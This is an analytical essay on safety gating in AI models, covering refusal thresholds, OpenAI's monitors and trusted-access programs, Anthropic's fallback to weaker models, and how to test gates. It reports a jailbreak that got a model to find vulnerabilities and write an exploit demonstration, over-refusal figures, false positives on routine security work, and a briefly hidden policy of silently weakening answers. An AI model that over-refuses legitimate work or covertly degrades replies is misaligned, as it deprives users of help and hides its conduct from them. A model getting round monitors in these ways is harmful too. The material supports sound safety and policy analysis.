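Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The production pair was o3, trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, trained to give safe completions. These two also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so safety training can't fully explain GPT-5 Thinking's better results.

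The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The effect was smaller in the controlled pair, where safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer but left safety on benign and malicious prompts about the same. Safety got slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

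Helpfulness rose in both pairs. The largest gain in the controlled pair was more than one point on a four-point scale, and it came on malicious prompts. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal that adds safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a full point without helping with the task. The averages also include only safe answers. If a model answers the hardest prompts unsafely, those prompts don't count toward its helpfulness score, so the two averages in each pair come from somewhat different prompts.

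Safe completions also seem to make the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the number of moderately or highly harmful answers per prompt fell by an even larger proportion. In the controlled pair, both models were equally safe on the biology prompts, and helpfulness rose by about half a point with the new training. GPT-5's safety gain on biology may therefore come more from its other improvements than from that training.

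OpenAI designed these tests, supplied the prompts and used its own model to grade the answers. As a partial check, Yuan and colleagues had people compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers in each set of comparisons. The reviewers didn't know which model had written each response, and they used their own judgement because they hadn't seen OpenAI's policy.

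| Reviewers' verdict | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: response is safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: response is safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: more helpful of the two | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer responses in the controlled pair, and to half as many in the production pair. This is the best evidence that the method works, since the controlled pair isolates the effect of the training and the reviewers did not apply the policy that the model had learned. But the gain in safety is small, and most of the benefit is in helpfulness. In the loss table, safe-completion training mainly lowers d0, the loss when the model redirects a benign user.

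### The threshold implied by the reward

Yuan and colleagues don't relate their reward to a loss table, but it implies a threshold of its own. Suppose that any violation earns zero, and that the model can give either a direct answer or an alternative that is certain to be safe. Let D be the helpfulness of the direct answer, A the helpfulness of the alternative, and v the chance that the direct answer violates the policy. The expected rewards are:

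- direct answer: (1 − v) D
- safe alternative: A

The direct answer has the higher expected reward when

v < 1 − A/D

If the alternative is half as helpful as the direct answer, the cut-off is 0.5, so the model does best to answer directly even when there is a 40% chance of a violation. The lower threshold in the worked loss table was 1/96. The reward would produce a cut-off that low only if the alternative were 95/96 as helpful as the direct answer.

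The gap arises because the reward can't fall below zero. A dangerous answer earns zero, the same as a useless one, so a model that answers directly can lose at most the reward it would have earned from the alternative. In the loss table, answering a harmful request is 95 units worse than redirecting it, while redirecting a benign one loses only 1 unit. To get a cut-off of 1/96 when D is 1 and A is 0.5, the developers would have to set the reward for a violation at −47. The next table compares the two versions.

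| Chance of a violation | Direct answer if a violation earns 0 | Direct answer if a violation earns −47 | Safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | −13.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | −27.80 | 0.50 |

The comparison is loose because v is the chance that the grader will find a violation in a particular text, whereas p is the chance that the user means harm. The text usually makes clear whether there is a violation, so v is close to 0 or 1 for most answers, and any cut-off in between would lead to the same choice. The cut-off matters for borderline answers and for unfamiliar requests, where the model can't predict the grade.

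The safety score is also a graded rating, not a probability. With partial scores, the direct answer earns a higher reward whenever its average safety score is above A/D. An answer that is certain to be a mild violation, with a safety score of 0.7, would then earn more than a perfectly safe alternative that is half as helpful. At the bottom of the scale, a definite violation scores 0 whether it concerns a scam email or a pathogen, so harms that differ in severity by a factor of thousands get the same reward.

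Policy writers can make up for some of this by drawing the line for biology well short of the dangerous details, so that an answer slightly over it does little damage. But some other part of the system has to stop the rare answer that goes far over the line, because the reward for that answer is no lower than for any other definite violation.

A reliable second layer would also justify a higher threshold in the model. Suppose a separate classifier stops 99% of harmful answers, both direct and redirected, and ignore its false positives. In the worked example, the additional loss from complying with a harmful request falls from 95 to 0.95, and the lower threshold rises from 0.010 to 0.51. If the classifier stops only 90%, the threshold should be about 0.095.

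Other layers are also necessary because a grader that checks one response at a time will not detect harm that arises only when responses are combined. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and tools into a harmful workflow.

### The layers around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Safe-completion training alone would hardly be enough protection for such a model.

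In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers monitor Astra's activations as it writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A two-tier monitor also scans every conversation. Fast classifiers first detect whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. They pass anything relevant to a reasoning model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. As with the escalation in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, most people whose conversations reach the second tier will probably never know.

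The monitor is stricter than the model and blocks some dual-use help that the model's training allows, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or carrying out large-scale vulnerability research.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusing fewer harmless ones. Biology is an exception. The next table gives the models' scores without the monitor.

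| Biology prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe response | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use: safe response | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign: no needless refusal | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Needless refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, while unsafe responses to severe prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. If one biology request in 1,000 were severe and the rest were benign, the change would cause about 200 extra needless refusals for each unsafe answer it prevented. A test of both models by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gives a similar figure. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2%, and allowed 95.3% of benign ones, down from 99%. At the same base rate, that is about 220 extra needless refusals for each additional harmful request refused.

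Both test sets are probably harder than ordinary traffic, so the true ratio could be quite different. Still, an operator who considers a harmful answer about pathogens as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals, as in the earlier example, would accept a ratio of 200, while one who considers it as bad as 100 would not.

"Safe completion" now has a second meaning, which can mislead readers. In the system card, the safe completion rate is the share of responses that the policy does not disallow. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the rate is informative only alongside a measure of needless refusals. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, had high scores on tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). OpenAI suggests that some of those scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

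### When the model layer slips

Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models, though half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training.

The improvement did not fully carry over to the next version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, and rated both Critical for cybersecurity. Citing the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and that OpenAI responded by changing where the models refuse high-risk requests.

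SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model on requests for help with evading biological screening. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused, unlike earlier models under the same conditions. With all the production safeguards on, every version refused throughout the assessment. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

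The case supports the argument for a second layer, since the classifiers would have stopped these requests even if OpenAI had released the early version. But a test of the complete system would have missed the failure, and no one would have known that the classifiers were the only effective protection. Operators should therefore test each layer with the others switched off.

### Bringing the user back in

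Safe completions were meant to make the user's identity and purpose less important, but OpenAI's 2026 safeguards rely on both. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI switches Astra to a stricter refusal boundary, which rules out most of the dual-use cyber help available to other users. It has also expanded the context its monitors consider for these accounts, which addresses the problem of individually harmless steps that add up to something harmful. The threshold formula supports this treatment, because a history of suspicious requests raises the prior odds that the next one is harmful.

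OpenAI also applies stricter thresholds to users whom it knows or predicts to be under 18, on subjects such as eating disorders, sexual content and dangerous challenges. It bases these thresholds on the principles for teenagers in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. A teenager who asks about extreme dieting is no more likely to be malicious than an adult, but the answer may do the teenager more harm, so c1 in the loss table rises while p stays the same.

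OpenAI began applying safeguards for "High" cyber capability to a general-purpose model in March 2026, according to its *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Its Trusted Access for Cyber program gives vetted defenders fewer refusals. When the program covered GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed malware analysis, reverse engineering and checking patches among the permitted tasks. It still blocked stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems for everyone.

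The program, now also called Daybreak, has expanded along with the models. In August 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had split the program into two tiers, with a more advanced model for the higher tier. In November, the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws within limits set by researchers.

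The relevant form of access for Astra is called Daybreak Blue. The table shows how often the models completed two kinds of security work with and without it.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, default | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit is a small program that proves a flaw is real. Defenders use these exploits to decide what to fix first, but attackers can turn them into weapons. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test it. With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed every test task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. However, even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that went beyond the access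 program's intended scope.

A modest change in the odds of harm can't explain the difference between 2.4% and 92%. With the losses from the worked example, refusing is best only if p is above 0.375, and complying is best only if p is below 1/96. For the same losses to justify refusing before verification and complying after it, verification would have to reduce the odds of harm at least 57-fold. Verifying a bank's security team may reduce them that much, but an identity check on an individual probably wouldn't.

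A simpler explanation is that exploits leave little room for a middle band. A proof of concept either works or it doesn't, and a vague description of one may not help a defender much. If redirecting isn't worthwhile, a single threshold separates complying from refusing, and verification only has to move p across it. OpenAI has not published the losses or probabilities behind its policy, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

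Verification reduces the odds only while the verified person controls the account. Individual members therefore get standard access unless they turn on stronger account security. OpenAI is also restricting access for high-risk organisations and in high-risk jurisdictions. These restrictions raise the same question of fairness as basing the odds on nationality.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, OpenAI said it expected the default safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intends. It warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers had access for advanced cyber work, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Starting strict and loosening later makes sense when an operator is unsure how much harm its errors would cause, because it can reverse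 a wrongful refusal more easily than a successful attack.

### Routing people instead of requests

In the safeguards OpenAI describes for Astra, the monitor pauses or blocks an answer, and most other measures apply to the whole account. If an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, remove the most advanced biology or cyber abilities, or ban the user. If a business serves many people through one account and labels its traffic with an identifier for each end user, OpenAI can apply these measures to individual end users. Anthropic passes a single flagged request to a weaker model, but the safeguards OpenAI describes don't include this.

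Account-level decisions can draw on far more evidence than a single request provides, and they are harder to get around by rewording a question. But OpenAI calls them "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". A programmer who needs one proof of concept to convince a manager that a flaw is serious will probably be refused, and the remedy is to apply for a program designed for people who do this work regularly.

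## How Anthropic sends flagged requests to weaker models

Anthropic's main safeguard acts on single requests, not whole accounts. When a classifier flags a request to one of Anthropic's strongest Claude models, a weaker Claude model usually answers it instead, and the user gets a notice about the change.

### Which model answers

Claude Fable 5.2 belongs to Anthropic's most capable class of models, and Opus 5.5 to the class below it. Classifiers check every request to either model and everything the model reads. The next table combines Anthropic's help page for Fable with the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

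| Subject of the flagged request | From Fable 5.2 | From Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Frontier model development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | No fallback | No fallback |

Frontier model development covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training large models. Opus 5 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. It has no fallback for biology because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks.

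After a switch, the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If they do, the gate may flag the conversation again because the original message is still in it. If a user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

Developers who call the models from their own software through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have configured fallback. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), published at launch, explains that developers must include the setting in every call, including calls from retry buttons and secondary agents. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, fallback keeps the text already sent and Opus continues from there.

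The default matters because a cut-off suited to fallback is too strict for refusal. Under the weaker-model losses assumed earlier, a wrongful refusal has a loss of 1, a harmful answer 100, and fallback 0.25 for a benign request and 20 for a harmful one. Fallback becomes the best action at p = 0.0031, but a gate that can only comply or refuse should start refusing at 0.0099. At p = 0.005, the expected loss is 0.35 for fallback, 0.50 for a full answer and almost 1 for refusing, which is what happens if a developer forgets the setting.

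### Four categories of cyber use

In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, evading antivirus software, hijacking internet routes | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
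| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, incident response, reverse-engineering malware | Allow, apart from false positives |

"Block" here means that Fable doesn't answer, although Opus 4.8 still may.

The categories describe activities rather than people, and they combine probability with severity much as a loss table does. Defenders regularly practise evading detection and copying data out of a network, but Anthropic prohibits both because they can do so much damage and appear so often in real attacks. When the potential damage, c1, is that large, a request can be prohibited even if most people who send it are honest.

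The July rule on finding vulnerabilities also roughly reflects the added share, the part of the harm that a refusal would prevent. If many widely available models can find a flaw, refusing prevents almost no harm, and defenders gain from having Fable find and fix it. The added share is large when only Fable can find the flaw, so Anthropic meant to block only searches for flaws of that kind.

### The safety margin

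Anthropic's classifiers also flag requests that the company believes are probably benign. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being flagged, so in the terms used here, the lower threshold is very low.

Launch figures allow a rough check on whether such a low threshold makes sense. Anthropic reported that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Suppose the true figure was 5%, one session in 10,000 was harmful, and the gate caught every harmful one. Of every 10,000 sessions, 500 would then be flagged, and 499 of those would be benign. Suppose also that fallback does a quarter as much harm as a refusal when the session is benign, and lets through a fifth of the damage when it is harmful. Flagging all 500 is then better than flagging none if a harmful answer is at least 156 times as bad as a wrongful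 refusal. If the gate refused those sessions outright, the ratio would have to be at least 499. Fallback therefore makes a broad gate much easier to defend, although the least suspicious flagged sessions would need a higher ratio than the average.

As with worst-case losses, lowering a derived threshold further "to be safe" counts the harm twice unless the margin covers something the loss table leaves out. Here the margin covers attackers' ability to manipulate p. Suppose a jailbreak makes the odds of harm look ten times lower than they are. A request with a true p of 0.05 then gets an estimated p of about 0.005, which would pass at a threshold of 0.01 but not at 0.003. Anthropic similarly argues that a minor jailbreak gets an attacker into the margin, where the newly available help is unlikely to be dangerous.

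### From the June launch to the September update

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It later explained that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. Starting with broad classifiers let people use the model for everything else in the meantime.

The gate soon drew complaints. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic's July list classes incident response as benign, so these were false positives by the company's own standard. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the gate might block some benign requests at first and that Anthropic was working to improve it.

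The first change made the gate stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12 the US government responded to their report by imposing export controls. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. The new classifier also flags more benign requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

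The harm from these answers can't justify that trade. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 and several other models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Sending such a request to Opus 4.8 therefore prevents very little harm, unless Opus 4.8's own gate stops it. Because c1 − d1 is close to zero, the lower threshold rises towards 1 and the gate should comply. One possible reason to block these requests anyway is that the margin helps against more serious jailbreaks. Another is that the controls had made the whole model unavailable, a loss that a table for single requests doesn't include.

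The August update instead cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Raising the cut-off can produce such a drop by flagging fewer benign requests, but it also misses more harmful ones. Improving the classifier can flag fewer benign requests without missing more harmful ones. The invented figures below are for 100,000 benign biology requests and 100 harmful ones.

| Gate | Benign requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
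|---|---|---|
| Original | 40,000 | 1 |
| Same classifier, higher cut-off | 6,000 | 10 |
| Better classifier | 6,000 | 1 |

Both changes spare 34,000 benign users a fallback. At a loss of 0.25 per fallback, this reduces the total loss by 8,500. The higher cut-off also misses nine more harmful requests. If a harmful answer has a loss of 1,000 and fallback prevents four fifths of it, those misses add 7,200, so raising the cut-off is barely worthwhile. If a harmful answer has a loss of 10,000, they add 72,000, which is far more than the reduction.

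In the August change, Anthropic mainly improved the classifier, then moved the boundary. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says the classifier got better at separating benign from dual-use questions, which let it move the boundary. It also checked that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. But it published no miss rates, so outsiders can't tell whether achieving some of the 85% meant missing more harm.

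In August the figure referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. Since requests about dual-use research still fall back to a weaker model, both descriptions can be right only if nearly all the fallbacks in the test came from elementary questions.

The September 1 update to Fable 5.1 cut cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by about 60%. Part of this drop came from a policy change that lets Fable look for software vulnerabilities. The old policy was meant to block those requests, so allowing them doesn't show whether the classifier has become more accurate. Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to Opus. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)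 describes the update as an answer to a major criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

### Hidden and visible redirection

When Fable 5 launched, its system card, Anthropic's long safety document for the model, said that Fable 5 would be less effective on requests about frontier model development and that users would not be told (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Instead of switching models, Anthropic would alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activations or make small changes to its weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

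The effect on those organisations does not seem negligible, even though the first percentage is small. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect at least 30% of their requests. They probably send much more than average, which would lower the share, but an AI laboratory could still have run into the limits often.

Willison objected to "a model that silently corrupts its replies". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible cyber and biology filters as frustrating but consistent, and called the hidden limits the damaging part. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Howard argued the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have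 it.

Anthropic reversed the policy a day after the launch and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that it originally hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore takes time to make robust, while a hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives.

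An attacker who sees an open refusal knows to try again with different wording, so hiding the redirection may reduce the loss from harmful requests. But hiding it also raises d0, possibly above the loss from refusing. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who unknowingly relies on weakened advice may waste weeks on a failed experiment. If d0 is larger than r0, refusing openly is better at every p, unless the refusal gives attackers enough useful information to outweigh the difference.

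Hidden redirection also removes the evidence an operator needs to correct it. Users can't report a false positive they never notice, so complaints would have stayed low even if the 0.03% estimate had been far too optimistic. User ratings would not have helped much either. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants were fairly satisfied with partial answers that gave no sign that anything was missing.

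Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping the restriction. Its terms forbid using Claude to build competing systems, and it doesn't want foreign adversaries to use the model to optimise their own chips. An operator could enter both as losses in a table, but a customer might reasonably assign zero loss to helping someone build a competing system.

### Two gates in a row

The next table shows how the thresholds change as the weaker model gives harmful users less help. The losses are again 100 for a harmful answer and 0.25 for sending a benign request to the weaker model.

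| Damage the fallback lets through | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0031 | 0.036 |
| 5% | 0.0026 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.43 |

The lower threshold hardly changes, while the upper one rises twelvefold. If the weaker model gives attackers almost no help, the middle band, where requests are redirected to that model, covers nearly all flagged requests, and there is little reason to refuse outright. This is consistent with a gate that usually sends flagged requests to the weaker model, whether they look mildly suspicious or clearly criminal.

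The weaker model has its own safeguards for clearly criminal requests. In July, Anthropic described safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models that block prohibited and high-risk dual-use cyber requests. When Fable sends a request for ransomware to Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8 should therefore block it too.

Two gates in a row reproduce the three-action rule exactly if both assign the same p to each request. Once a request has reached the weaker model, the only choice left is between that model's answer and a refusal, which are equally good at the upper threshold. The first gate therefore needs only the lower threshold, and the second needs only the upper one. If the gates assign different values of p, their errors can combine, and the second gate may refuse a benign request that the first should not have passed to it.

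This sequence also shows that the real middle band in cybersecurity is narrow. Under the July rules, Fable blocks penetration testing as high-risk dual use, and Opus 4.8 blocks it for the same reason unless the user has special access. Fallback therefore effectively still ends in a refusal when an unverified user asks for penetration testing. The requests Opus answers are mostly low-risk or benign, so they come largely from the safety margin.

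### Where the policy fits a loss table

A loss table can explain Anthropic's choice of fallback model. In June, Anthropic sent flagged biology requests to Opus 4.8, and by August it was sending them to Opus 5. A stronger fallback reduces d0, and it is worth using as long as it doesn't raise d1 too much. Anthropic's judgment that Opus 5 lacks Fable's ability in biology concerns d1.

Published benchmark scores give a rough estimate of d0. Fable 5.1 completed 52.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agentic scientific research, and Opus 5 completed 29.0%. On CursorBench, a programming test, they scored 73.4% and 70.0%. If failing a task is as bad as being refused, d0 for falling back to Opus 5 is about 0.45 on the science tasks and 0.05 on the programming tasks. The science figure may be too low, because Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, and Opus 5 completed some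 of the biology tasks in its place. A biologist with a hard problem therefore loses far more from fallback than the assumed 0.25.

Anthropic has published neither losses nor probabilities for these gates, so nobody outside the company can check whether the cut-offs follow from them. It has published detection and false positive rates for a different system, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The flags help people find misuse afterwards and don't block answers, so a 1% rate that is tolerable there might be much too high for refusals. The rates are also measured against the other classifier's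 classifications, not confirmed misuse.

Reasoning extraction is another awkward case. Competitors can train models on Claude's outputs, which is called distillation, and Claude's reasoning is especially useful for this. At launch, requests that the classifiers linked to distillation fell back to Opus 4.8, but attempts to extract reasoning now get no fallback. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. One possible reason is that a weaker model's reasoning is also valuable to a competitor, so d1 is close to c1 and redirecting achieves little. Refusing may also do little harm to benign users, since they can still ask Claude to explain an answer in the ordinary way. But a table that assigns a loss to one request describes distillation badly, because distillation often involves thousands of fake accounts, each sending requests that do almost no harm alone.

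The billing rules have a similar purpose. When a biology, distillation or frontier-development classifier blocks a request before any output appears, Anthropic charges for the input, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge for such blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity, and in June it charged for no such blocks in any category. Charging makes it more expensive to probe the classifiers, but it also raises d0 for honest users, and a higher d0 would normally call for a higher threshold. Anthropic limits the harm by charging only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest. However, it doesn't count a flag on dual-use virology as a false positive, so a vaccine researcher may have to pay for a legitimate question that was blocked.

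Because a conversation stays on the weaker model, a false positive also causes a greater loss than a table for single requests shows. If ten answers in a row come from Opus and each has a loss of 0.25, the total is 2.5, and the lower threshold rises from 0.0031 to about 0.030. Users who notice the switch can reverse it, so the true threshold is probably between these two values.

### Verified access

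When its safeguards keep interrupting people's legitimate work, Anthropic's solution is to verify who those people are. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026, which cover recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models. Mythos 5.1, for example, is Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards for vetted users.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
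| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

The requirements get stricter as the potential harm increases, as the threshold formula implies. If c1 − d1 is ten times as large for an attack on a power grid as for an ordinary exploit, the applicant's p must be about a tenth as large. Red Team Access requires, among other things, background checks and organisation-controlled devices. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant in depth.

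Verification is a form of human review, but one review covers many requests. Defense Access decisions have a two-day target, which would be too long to wait for an answer to a single question but is short when spread over a year of work. Red Team reviews have a two-week target but currently take longer because demand is high.

Every access tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and any request with stated malicious intent, and approved users may still be blocked wrongly. Malware analysis is on the list for Defense Access even though the July categories treated reverse-engineering malware as benign, which suggests that the safety margin still catches some of this work.

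Anthropic can turn an organisation down for reasons other than the organisation's own intentions. In an earlier October version of the page, Anthropic said that it also considers whether a government could compel access and whether the capabilities might be passed on. It takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest applicant can therefore have a high p, because p depends on everyone who may end up using the answer.

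Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes the process under the earlier, single-tier program. Claude Code rejected a request with a message that it "appears to violate our Usage Policy", and Anthropic approved Helton's application a few days later. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Because the safety margin is so wide, most people who see such a message have probably done nothing wrong.

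The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology, giving verified organisations access to Mythos 5.1 for internal research and development. Its biology safeguards are designed for professional work, and all other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Anthropic still advises biologists outside the program against using Fable for professional research or drug development, because so many of their questions would go to Opus 5.

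## Testing the thresholds and revising them as users adapt

Any of the losses, probabilities or labels behind a gate may be wrong, so the operator has to test the gate on held-out traffic. This traffic consists of labelled requests that were not used to fit the classifier, the calibration map or the thresholds.

### Average loss on held-out traffic

The operator calculates the average loss per request from the gate's actions. The next table sorts 100,000 invented requests, 100 of them harmful, into five groups by calibrated probability and gives each group's total loss under each action. The losses are the same as in the earlier worked example: 100 for answering a harmful request, 5 for redirecting a harmful request, 1 for redirecting a benign request and 4 for refusing a benign request.

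| p | Requests | Harmful | Comply | Redirect | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 90,000 | 18 | 1,800 | 90,072 | 359,928 |
| 0.002 | 9,000 | 18 | 1,800 | 9,072 | 35,928 |
| 0.03 | 900 | 27 | 2,700 | 1,008 | 3,492 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 20 | 2,000 | 160 | 240 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 17 | 1,700 | 88 | 12 |

With thresholds of 1/96 and 0.375, the gate answers the first two groups, redirects the next two and refuses the last. Its total loss is 4,780, or about 0.048 per request. Always complying would lose 10,000, always redirecting 100,400 and always refusing 399,600. A gate that can't beat the best of these three policies isn't worth running. Here the best is always complying, which is also the result of applying the thresholds to the base rate of 0.001 alone.

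Accuracy would reverse this ranking, scoring always complying at 99.9% and the gate at 99.0%. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy is average loss with both errors counted as equally bad. They surveyed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences.

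The 36 harmful requests that the gate answers account for 3,600 of the 4,780 total. If reviewers label a random 5% of the answered traffic, they will find about two of the 36 on average, with a 16% chance of finding none. Each one they find adds 2,000 to the estimated total. Measuring the miss rate on a separate set of known harmful requests and weighting it by the base rate gives a steadier estimate, provided those requests resemble the harmful ones in real traffic.

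Plotting the total loss against each threshold shows which one needs to be set more precisely. Reducing the lower threshold to 0.001 raises the loss to 12,052, and increasing it to 0.1 gives 6,472. Moving the upper threshold to 0.1 or 0.9 changes the total by less than 2%. A team with this traffic should therefore focus on tuning the lower threshold.

The loss table needs the same treatment. For a fixed gate, the total loss changes linearly with each entry, at a rate equal to the number of requests the entry applies to. If c1, the loss from answering a harmful request, could be between 50 and 200, the total ranges from 2,980 to 8,380. If d0, the loss from redirecting a benign request, could be between 0.5 and 2, the total ranges only from about 4,310 to 5,710.

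Plotting two candidate gates on the same axes is even more useful. The stricter gate, with a lower threshold of 0.001, has the smaller loss only when c1 is above 504. People who disagree about whether c1 is 100 or 300 can therefore still agree on which gate to use, because the less strict one has the smaller loss at both values.

### Net benefit

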